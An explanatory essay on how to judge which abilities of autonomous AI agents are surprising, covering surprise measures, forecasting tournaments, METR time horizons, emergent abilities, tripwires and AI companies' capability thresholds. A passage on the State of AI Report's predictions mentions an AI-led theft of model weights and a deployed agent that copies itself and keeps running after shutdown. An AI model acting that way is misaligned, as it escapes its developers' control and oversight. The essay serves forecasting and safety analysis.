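# Which abilities of autonomous AI agents would be surprising, and how to test for them

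## What makes an agent's behaviour surprising

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a bank account. Whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent told to "find out why this website is slow and fix it" might read the site's code, run a test, change a setting, test again and continue until the site loads quickly or the budget runs out. Agents now find flaws in software, work through long projects, do paid work and set up groups with rules. Some observers call most of the prominent cases astonishing, while others reply that anyone who followed the field saw them coming.

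An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a schedule. A typical scaffold runs in a loop. It sends the model the goal and a record of everything done so far, and the model writes the next action, for example a command. The scaffold then runs the command and adds the output to the record. A scaffold that also saves notes to a file can let an agent keep information it would otherwise lose, without any change to the model. Similarly, an agent that checks its email at six every morning does so because somebody set a timer in the scaffold.

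### Four abilities, in ordinary and demanding forms

Many of these disputes are about four abilities, and people often misunderstand each other because one means an easy form of the ability and the other means a hard one.

Vulnerabilities are flaws in software that let someone make it do what its owner did not allow. Finding one can be an ordinary task, as when an agent reads a small program and points out a well-known mistake, such as passing whatever a visitor types on a login page straight to the database. A demanding task is to find a zero-day (a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, and so not yet fixed) in a browser that specialists have searched for years, without being told where to look.

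"Coordinating a multi-step project" can describe one agent that splits a programming job into five parts, gives them to copies of itself and combines the results the same afternoon. It can also describe a team of agents that works for weeks, notices when one member's changes have broken another's, and finishes a project that no person had divided into steps beforehand.

In early 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander found a small example of an agent earning money on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people watch. As he describes in *Moltbook*, one agent offered $1 in cryptocurrency for a product review, and at least one other agent seems to have written the review and collected the dollar, quite possibly without human help. A much more demanding example would be a business that finds its own customers, pays for its own computing and stays profitable for months with no person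 running it.

Agents form an institution, in an ordinary sense, when they settle on a common way of doing something. *Contemporary Agent Technology*, a 2025 survey, cites studies in which shared conventions arose spontaneously in decentralised populations of agents. It would be much more surprising if a network wrote a rule against spam, assigned some members to remove spam, and still applied the rule after those members had left.

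### Measuring surprise

A result is surprising to the extent that forecasts made before anyone knew it gave it a low probability. If *p* is the forecast probability, then

surprise = −log₂ *p*

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin that lands heads carries 1 bit.

Suppose that in January a panel of security researchers estimates a 1 in 8 chance that an agent will find a zero-day in a certain browser, unaided, by December. If an agent does, the panel's surprise is −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. The surprise is 1 bit for a panel that said 1 in 2, and about 10 bits for a sceptic who said 1 in 1,000. If no agent has done it by December, the first panel's surprise is −log₂(7/8), or about 0.2 bits, because it mostly expected that outcome. The logarithm makes surprises from independent results add up. If two such results had forecasts of 1/8 and 1/4, the probability of both is 1/32, which gives 5 bits of surprise,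 the sum of 3 and 2.

The forecast has to name a class of outcomes. Otherwise, an observer can make almost any result look surprising by describing it narrowly, or inevitable by describing it broadly. For example, any email an agent writes is very improbable if described closely enough, because nobody could have predicted its exact wording.

Low probability is also a different thing from news. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (2005), proposed to measure how far an observation moves the observer's beliefs. The observer starts with a probability P(M) for each hypothesis M about the world, sees some data D, and updates to P(M|D) by Bayes' theorem. Bayesian surprise is the distance between the two sets of beliefs:

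Bayesian surprise = Σ P(M|D) × log₂ [ P(M|D) / P(M) ]

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. If the data leave the beliefs where they were, the surprise is zero. Itti and Baldi named the unit the "wow": one wow corresponds to a doubling of the probability of a single hypothesis.

An invented example shows how the two measures differ. Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that agents can find a certain kind of flaw unaided, and 0.8 to the hypothesis that they can't. A reported success has a probability of 0.6 under the first hypothesis and 0.05 under the second, since luck or hidden help might also produce one. The overall probability of a success is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16, so a success carries about 2.6 bits by the forecast measure. It also raises the observer's belief in unaided ability from 0.2 to 0.75, which is about 1 wow. Now suppose the agent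 writes its report in rhyming couplets, and both hypotheses give this a probability of 1 in 1,000. That carries about 10 bits but no wows, because it doesn't change the observer's belief about whether agents can find flaws unaided.

*Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) describes Itti and Baldi's example of a television that suddenly shows static. The first frame of static changes the viewer's belief about whether the television is working. The pixels in each later frame are just as unpredictable, but they don't change that belief. A stream of strange posts by agents may affect readers in the same way.

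Itti and Baldi also tested the idea on people by recording the eye movements of eight viewers across 50 video clips and computing how surprising each part of the picture was. About 72% of 10,192 eye movements went to places more surprising than the average, rising to 84% where all four viewers of a clip chose the same target. The surprise measure scored nearly 20% better than the next best measure, which looked for outliers. This supports the claim that belief change tracks attention better than rarity alone, although the experiment concerned patches of an image, which are very different from opinions about AI. In a later version of the paper, Itti and Baldi (2009) stressed that an observation counts as surprising only if it substantially affects beliefs, however rare it is.

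Neither measure is definitive. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) sorts 18 definitions and separates "puzzlement" (how odd the observation was) from "enlightenment" (how much the observer learned from it). According to *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025), the forecast measure treats improbability as if it were a gain in knowledge, while Bayesian surprise becomes insensitive, because any new observation barely changes the beliefs of an observer who has already seen a lot of data. For agents, the choice between the two measures is mostly practical. Forecasters publish probabilities for events, but they rarely publish the full list of hypotheses, with a likelihood for each, needed to calculate their Bayesian surprise. From here on, "surprise" alone means improbability under a forecast made beforehand.

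### Four questions to ask of any case

A number of bits is only as good as the description of what happened, so each case needs four questions:

1. What probability did informed people give the result before they knew it?
2. Do the prompt, the training text or the human contribution account for it?
3. Does it recur?
4. Does it change anything outside the conversation?

Often nobody wrote down beforehand how likely the behaviour was. Earlier results from weaker agents can then give a rough idea of what a careful person would have expected, though a forecast reconstructed after the event is suspect.

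The human contribution is everything people supplied: prompts, plans, corrections, accounts, money and the choice of which result to show. It affects how surprising a behaviour is because the probability in the formula depends on what the agent started with. An agent with the prompt "go and have a good time" might have a 1 in 100 chance of founding a religion, so doing it would count as 6.6 bits. With the prompt "start a religion", the chance might be 95%, and founding one would count as less than a tenth of a bit. Alexander makes this distinction for Moltbook and calls the second kind of behaviour mere "order execution". He looked for people's accounts of the prompts they had used and found only four, most of which described some version of "go viral" or "be crazy". He points out that four is a small number and that people who had scripted their agents closely may not have wanted to say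 so.

Training text is harder to account for. Models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including forum arguments and stories about robots that rebel, so an agent that posts a manifesto on a forum for robots could be imitating what it was trained on. Imitation less easily explains a working attack on a flaw that nobody had described, even if every technique in the attack is familiar.

Recurrence matters because the behaviour people see is selected for being striking. If each of 10,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of posting a plan to overthrow its owner, about ten will do it, and screenshots of those ten will be shared more widely than anything the rest wrote, so people are almost certain to see one. An ability that people can rely on, or need to defend against, has to appear again when someone sets the same kind of task under the same conditions.

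### Real causes and real effects

The question about changes outside the conversation comes from Alexander, who wanted a way to discuss agents without first deciding whether they are conscious. He asks whether what an agent writes has real causes and effects.

Suppose an agent posts that it hates its life because its owner is making it work on a tiresome cryptocurrency site. The post has real causes if the site exists and the agent is more likely to complain when the project is full of bugs. It has real effects if the agent, told the next day to make money and offered a choice between another cryptocurrency site and an online shop, tends to choose the shop. An observer can check all of this without settling what the agent feels. Similarly, if some agents start a religion that forbids using tools on the Sabbath, their owners can check whether the work goes undone one day a week.

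Alexander illustrates the difference between pretence and reality with a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair. The man keeps asking what a real barbarian would do, and does it, until he has gathered a horde, robbed the local bank, defeated the police and overthrown the mayor. By then it makes little sense to ask whether he is only acting. Similarly, a model that "pretends" to write a program has written one if the result compiles and runs. Alexander concluded that the agents he watched mostly can't produce the real results their roles call for.

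An agent's behaviour can meet some of the criteria and fail others. One agent on Moltbook thanked another for a method of working that had saved it from weeks of debate about software design. Alexander nearly took this for a real effect until he noticed that agents of this type had existed for only a few weeks and that none could think about a design for that long, so the story had no real cause. The opposite failure is also common. A post can move money even though a person wrote every word of it, in which case the effect is real but can't be credited to the agent. We therefore need to ask about human contribution as well as effects.

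### When a change is qualitative

Under a strict definition, an agent's abilities have changed qualitatively when a job that needed a person no longer does, so the supply of human labour stops limiting how much of that work gets done. People often claim such a change when an agent has only become faster.

If 100 specialists each work 2,000 hours a year and each vulnerability takes 10 hours of a specialist's time, they can find 20,000 a year. If agents cut the human part to one hour, the maximum rises to 200,000, and if only five minutes of approval remain, it rises to 2.4 million. In each case, the number of specialists still sets the limit. Once the human part falls to zero, the limit becomes computing power and money, and anyone who has those can expand at will. Alexander expected such a change to spread very fast. He wrote that as soon as agents could trade cryptocurrency autonomously,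 tens of thousands of them would be doing it.

When an agent succeeds once in twenty attempts, someone still has to pick out the success, and this human contribution is easy to overlook. A machine can pick out the successes for some software vulnerabilities, because making the program crash on demand shows that the vulnerability is real, but no such test exists for a business plan.

### Habits, norms and rules

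The word "institution" is particularly troublesome because agents readily produce charters and commandments. *A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995) treats institutions as lasting regularities in what people do, structured by rules, norms and shared strategies as well as by the physical world. Its grammar splits an institutional statement into up to five parts: who it applies to, whether they may or must act, what the action is, when it applies, and what happens if they don't comply. Crawford and Ostrom returned to the grammar in a chapter of Ostrom's *Understanding Institutional Diversity* (2005), from which these three examples come.

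| Part | Irrigation channels | Office microwave | Dropped phone call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | All villagers | Anyone who uses it | The person who placed the call |
| May, must or must not | Must not | Must | (none) |
| Does what | Let their animals trample the channels | Clean up their own mess | Calls back |
| When | Always | Always | When the line drops |
| Or else | The animal's owner pays a fine | (none) | (none) |
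| Kind | Rule | Norm | Shared strategy, or habit |

Ostrom counts a statement that ends in "or else" as a rule only if it meets three conditions. The group must have decided on the penalty collectively. Another rule or norm must allow or oblige somebody to impose it, since taking a neighbour's money is normally forbidden. And somebody must be responsible for watching for offenders. The group doesn't need a government to do this. On a network where no agent has the job of banning anyone, a post that threatens spammers with a ban is at most a norm. Ostrom also distinguishes rules on paper from rules in use, which the participants know and which affect what they do.

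A simple game shows why the distinctions matter. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 0.6 each, and if both defect, they get 0.2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other player gets nothing. In a single round, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A habit can change this if the players expect to meet again. Suppose both have the habit of cooperating until somebody defects, and then defecting for good. With *t* further rounds to come, cooperating gives a higher total payoff when 0.6 + 0.6*t* > 1 + 0.2*t*, which means *t* must be more than 1. A norm adds guilt, pride or reputation to the payoffs, and these must be worth more than 0.4 to sustain cooperation if the players won't meet again. A rule adds a fine, which must exceed 0.8 if half of all defections go unpunished and the players feel no guilt.

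Rules also create a problem, because a monitor who earns money only by catching offenders has no reason to keep watching once everyone obeys. The monitor therefore needs a norm, a wage or a rule too. An observer should see a habit of this kind weaken when the agents know they are meeting for the last time, and a rule weaken when the monitor leaves.

*Institutional AI* (2026) applies the grammar to AI agents without assuming that they feel guilt or pride, because it treats the grammar as a description of outside constraints on behaviour, whatever goes on inside. Who wrote the rules is a more serious concern. The survey of agent technology describes older systems of many interacting programs, in which designers set the norms and gave special "guardian" agents the power to fine or exclude offenders. If agents obey such a system, that shows its designers succeeded. People have also left many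 written rules. *Governance in Practice* (2026), for instance, uses a simplified version of the grammar to compare the documents in which open-source software projects set out who may do what. An agent that drafts a similar document shows only that it can write one. Crawford and Ostrom count even a shared habit as part of what makes up an institution, but the claim that agents have formed one usually implies a set of rules with roles and some means of enforcement, which lasts while its members change.

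### Whether surprise is worth measuring

An obvious objection is that surprise is a fact about forecasters, and that we learn nothing about machines from it. On Itti and Baldi's account, surprise exists only relative to an observer, so the same data can surprise one person and not another. The LessWrong Wiki entry *Reality is normal* calls surprise "the measure of a poor hypothesis". The objection is also practical, because an ability that everyone expected can matter far more than one that amazed people. If every expert gives a 95% chance that agents will soon find zero-days in bulk, their success carries only 0.07 bits of surprise, but criminals can still use the zero-days.

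That last point is right, and it is a reason to record importance separately from surprise. But surprise still matters because people plan by their forecasts. Companies decide how quickly to repair software, and governments decide what to regulate first, based on what they think agents can do, and surprise shows where they are wrong. A single case is weak evidence, because an event with a 1 in 8 chance should sometimes happen even if the forecast is right. Several surprises together are stronger evidence. A forecaster who gives 1 in 8 to each of ten independent events should expect about 5.4 bits of surprise in total. If four of the events happen, the total is about 13 bits. A forecaster with the right odds would see four or more only about 3% of the time, so it would be sensible to start revising the odds.

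A lack of surprise can also mislead, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in a 2007 post, *Beware the Unsurprised*. People who take startling data calmly may have had a model too vague for any data to contradict, may only want to look composed, or may not have taken in what the data imply. The third explanation fits a head of security who gave a 90% probability to agents discovering zero-days unaided, but whose company still installs software updates once a quarter.

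## Forecasts and thresholds written down in advance

Between June and October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares those answers with the forecasts.

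Four of the answers concern tests of AI. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, and the formula −log₂ *p* converts these probabilities into bits of surprise.

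| Result | Experts | Bits | Superforecasters | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 2.2 | 9.3% | 3.4 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 2.0 | 7.2% | 3.8 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 1.2 | 20.1% | 2.3 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 3.5 | 2.3% | 5.4 |

The experts' total is about 9 bits and the superforecasters' about 15. If each percentage is the chance of a result at least as good as the real one, even a forecaster with the right odds should expect about 1.4 bits of surprise per question, or just under 6 for all four. So the experts did somewhat badly and the superforecasters very badly. But adding the bits exaggerates this, because the four results aren't independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, which raised all the scores together, so the superforecasters' error was closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

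Both groups expected renewable hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, so they weren't simply cautious about technology. The median forecast for its 2024 cost was $3.50 per kilogram among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters, but the real cost was $7.50. Across the 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate, and that individuals in neither group could beat a rule that simply extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

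### Newer forecasts, and how they are doing

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects monthly forecasts from experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a post by the institute, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This is weaker evidence of rapid progress than the percentages suggest, because the set had only 15 problems, according to a comment under the post. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

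The panel's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about time horizons. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, defines a model's 80% time horizon as the length of task at which an agent should succeed four times in five, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

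On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was already more than the public's forecast for December, and only 18 minutes short of the experts'. A median forecast treats a higher result as being as likely as a lower one, so exceeding it doesn't make it wrong. The growth rate that the forecasts implied is more revealing. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which was METR's older estimate of the trend. By early 2026 there was evidence of much faster growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's updated figures, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon would reach about 7.5 hours by the end of the year.

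The same difference affects the longer forecasts. The median expert thought an 80% time horizon of eight hours would arrive by 2030, the median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. If the time horizon grew tenfold a year, it would reach eight hours about five months after Mythos Preview.

The result also depends on how METR draws the curve. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternatives to the usual curve raised the 80% time horizons of recent models by up to 100%. If this holds for Mythos Preview, the same test results could support a figure of about six hours, so anyone who forecasts this number is partly forecasting METR's choice of method. The 50% time horizon has a different problem. When METR added Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned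 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In late 2025, traders in a small prediction market, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, gave about a 15% chance to 16 hours or more. Such a result would carry 2.7 bits of information for those traders, but nobody could be very confident that the measurement was right.

The Forecasting Research Institute's next two survey waves covered other subjects. Wave 9 was about risks, and one of its questions shows how much the wording of a forecast can matter. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this suspension didn't count because Anthropic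 had already released the models. Wave 10 was about benefits, and its results are in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts in October 2026 and found that nearly all had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly, since things they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. Todd's own record is mixed. Todd's forecast of a six-hour 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 looked on track, but a forecast of 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the same date was far too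 low, as AI had scored 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

The 413 people who forecast 2025 AI progress for the AI Digest survey did better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their median forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Results beat the forecast on one benchmark, Cybench, which tests hacking skills. Most respondents expected fast progress, and the group's median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030. Some of the project's own staff, who were among the best forecasters overall, overestimated progress on two tests of software and research engineering, so people who take AI seriously don't always guess too low. The 2026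 survey closed on 25 January and can't be fully scored until the end of the year. By March, however, the researcher Ajeya Cotra had already written that a January forecast of time horizons looked far too low.

The annual State of AI Report makes bolder predictions, without probabilities. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine that are still open, most of them about agents. They include an AI-led cyberattack that steals the complete weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) from a leading lab, a deployed agent that copies itself elsewhere and keeps running after its original is shut down, and an autonomous team of AIs that beats human-led research given equal time and computing power. Of 69 predictions graded since 2018, the report's editors count 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Taking that 48% hit rate as a rough probability would make each new hit worth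 about 1 bit of surprise, but the rate is too high for the more dramatic predictions. Last year's forecast that agents would make over 5% of a major retailer's online sales missed.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, if not more. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within about two years and the top experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had improved so fast at mathematics. Many others revised their timelines that month. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi thinks the revisions were in the right direction but should have come months earlier.

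Patel's argument depends on progress carrying over from mathematics, where a proof can be checked, to research, where it's often unclear what a good result would look like. A week later, METR published some evidence against this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers had models design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that a forecaster shouldn't simply infer progress in research from progress in mathematics, though they don't show that models will take long to develop such judgement.

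### Why the forecasts miss

Todd attributes most of the errors to a change in the trend that forecasters didn't know whether to believe. In early 2025, the faster progress since 2024 might have been a blip, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. This is sensible, but errors in growth rates compound. If time horizons had been growing threefold a year and now grow tenfold, a compromise forecast of about 5.5-fold a year is too low by a factor of nearly two after one year and more than three after two.

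It was also reasonable to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* links the fast rate to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and predicts slower growth once this takes up a large share of the computing budget. A company that has raised that share from 1% to 50% can't make another fifty-fold increase. According to Todd, progress was still following the faster trend as of October 2026.

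On the kind of curve that Todd describes, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. People also tend to treat equal point gains as equal progress, so a forecaster who sees a score go from 2% to 4% might think AI has barely improved and expect 6% next. Anyone who adds two points a year will be badly surprised when the score reaches the middle of the range, even if the rate of progress hasn't changed.

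Forecasters' third mistake was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of the standing of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although full validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, so it would count as 3.8 bits of surprise. Todd attributes the mistake to an assumption that hard problems with known answers are much easier for AI than genuinely new ones. This is relevant to vulnerabilities because an agent that reproduces known attacks is in a similar position to a model that solves problems with known answers.

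Outsiders also have incomplete information, because companies have stronger models internally than the ones they have released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one step up at Mythos and no other change in speed. Progress appears to be accelerating when the unreleased models are included.

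The strongest objection to all this is that the forecasts look low only because people score them on benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He concludes that the tasks agents can manage in real research are much shorter than the extrapolations suggest, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives some of the figures. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In May, METR's tests had given Mythos Preview an 80% chance of success on tasks of roughly two to four hours. In October, OpenAI's agents were still failing about half of the real tasks of that length.

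The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but its direction is what we'd expect from the way METR builds its tests. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas real work depends on context that a newcomer doesn't have. METR also says that agents do worse on messier tasks. Someone who expected agents to do half a day of ordinary research work reliably by now would have been too optimistic, and someone who expected them to do half a day of well-specified programming only by 2030 would have been too pessimistic. Each could cite evidence against the other, and they'd have less to argue about if both had named the task. Still, OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, so Naam's data give little reason to expect agents to keep failing at real work for long.

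### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Some researchers have argued that certain abilities can't be forecast at all, because larger models acquire them in a jump. Ganguli and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers can forecast a language model's average error in predicting text well, because it falls along a smooth curve as they increase the data, computing power and model size, but that they can't forecast the model's abilities as easily. For example, versions of GPT-3 with up to 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) could hardly ever add three-digit numbers. The 13-billion version got about 8% right, and the 175-billion version about 80%.

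In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected many such cases and defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from the scoring. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved gradually with model size instead of suddenly. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough measure.

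Suppose an agent has a job with 20 steps, any mistake ruins it, and each new model makes half as many mistakes per step as the one before.

| Chance of a mistake at each step | Steps right, on average | Whole jobs right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 of 20 | 0.004% |
| 20% | 16 of 20 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 18 of 20 | 12% |
| 5% | 19 of 20 | 36% |
| 2.5% | 19.5 of 20 | 60% |
| 1.25% | 19.75 of 20 | 78% |

The middle column rises smoothly and then levels off. In the last column, the first two models have success rates near zero. A tester who gave each of them 50 attempts would probably see no successes from the first and might well see none from the second, then would see success rates rise from 12% to 60% over the next three models. Someone who had tracked mistakes per step could have forecast all of these success rates.

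The jump is still real. If the job is a break-in or a bank transfer, 19 correct steps out of 20 may be worth nothing, so the last column is the one that matters to a company or its attackers. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many jumps are predictable in principle, but a predictable jump can still be important. Their explanation also doesn't cover every case. Wei and colleagues had already noted that harsh scoring could disguise gradual gains, but thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice questions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found that models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their prediction error fell below a certain point, even with smoother measures.

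Work from 2025 brought the argument closer to agents. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Sinha and colleagues, starts from the same arithmetic as the table. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent and fatal, the number of steps it can complete half the time is

steps = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

which gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would look negligible on a test of single steps, makes the agent's longest feasible job ten times longer. Real agents depart from the formula in both directions. They can sometimes notice a mistake and repair it, but Sinha and colleagues also found that models became more likely to err after seeing their own earlier errors in the record.

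Chance can also produce jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained small models repeatedly from different random starting points and found that, on some tasks, the results fell into two clusters, one good and one bad. The odds of a good result changed gradually as models grew. A developer who trains only one model of each size sees a single good or bad result at each size, so a small change in the odds can look like a sudden new ability.

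The 2026 version of the dispute is about Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that the model represents more than eight months' worth of progress in two months. Among other evidence, the post notes that the model completed two out of three AI research tasks that would each take a human expert over 40 hours. It also warns that the model might be an outlier and that its announcement could easily have come earlier or later. The timing matters a lot because if a company improves a model steadily for eight months but shows it to the public only at the end, outsiders will see a jump.

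### Canaries and tripwires

If we can't rely on forecasts of dates, we can still decide in advance which developments should worry us. *Artificial Canaries* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, describes a way to find early warning signs, or "canaries". A group first chooses an outcome it cares about, such as AI that matches people across most tasks. Experts then list the milestones they think must come before it and draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it would help bring about. The canaries are the milestones with many arrows leading out of them, since progress on these would probably unlock progress on several others. One candidate in the paper's example was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and use it again in new situations.

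The method depends on the experts' map being right. A model might reach the outcome without reaching the canary first, or reach the canary without much else following. But unlike a plain list of dates, the method records how people thought developments were connected, which others can check later.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Holden Karnofsky describes tripwires, abilities that should trigger precautions agreed beforehand. Each ability and its precaution form an "if-then commitment". For instance, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that users can't easily get it to do so. Developers can agree on what they'd do without agreeing on when, or whether, a model will have the ability.

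Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a similar recommendation to governments in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They say too few AI forecasts have resolved for anyone to know whose probabilities to trust, so planners should decide in advance which observable events should prompt them to rethink their assumptions. Their examples include an AI system that can autonomously complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research.

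Both triggers would need more precise definitions before they could settle an argument. "Autonomously complete" doesn't specify how often the agent has to succeed or how much help it may have. A lab could also automate half of its research tasks without automating half of the difficult work. OpenAI's agents, for example, succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models to users.

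### The thresholds that companies use

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published documents that work somewhat like tripwires. The companies revise these documents often, so the date of a version matters. The 2025 versions addressed hacking and autonomous research roughly as follows.

| Company | Cyberattacks | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Responsible Scaling Policy) | No formal threshold, but a commitment to keep assessing the risk | Fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher; at a higher level, fit two years of average 2018–2024 progress into one |
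| OpenAI (Preparedness Framework) | "High": automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. "Critical": produce working zero-day attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help | "High": help each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. "Critical": fully automate AI research |
| Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework) | Give enough help with major attacks to add severe harm | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate, or automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost |

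Several companies have announced that a model has reached, or may have reached, a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The same year, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "alert threshold" for cyberattacks. The company sets this below the real threshold to give itself time, and concluded the model hadn't reached the real one.

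In February 2026, OpenAI began treating GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cybersecurity. It had tested the model on hacking contests, known vulnerabilities and simulated computer networks. OpenAI said the decision was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

These announcements are easy to misread. A company that says it can't rule something out may believe the probability is 90% or 20%, and the right precautions might be the same in both cases. But "OpenAI will treat a model as High by March" and "a model will be able to do what High describes by March" are separate forecasts, and the first can come true long before the second. A company might also take precautions without any threshold. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview from general release in spring 2026, and some members of the LEAP panel read this as evidence that dangerous abilities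 had arrived.

Whether AI had crossed one of the research thresholds became a practical question in November 2026. METR's staff had studied data inside Anthropic from August to October, including results from unreleased models. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the figure was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but describes the study as the work of colleagues, concluded from it that AI appeared to have crossed Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

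This surprised people who seemed well placed to predict it. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Nobody appears to have published a probability for a figure near 2, so we can't measure the surprise in bits.

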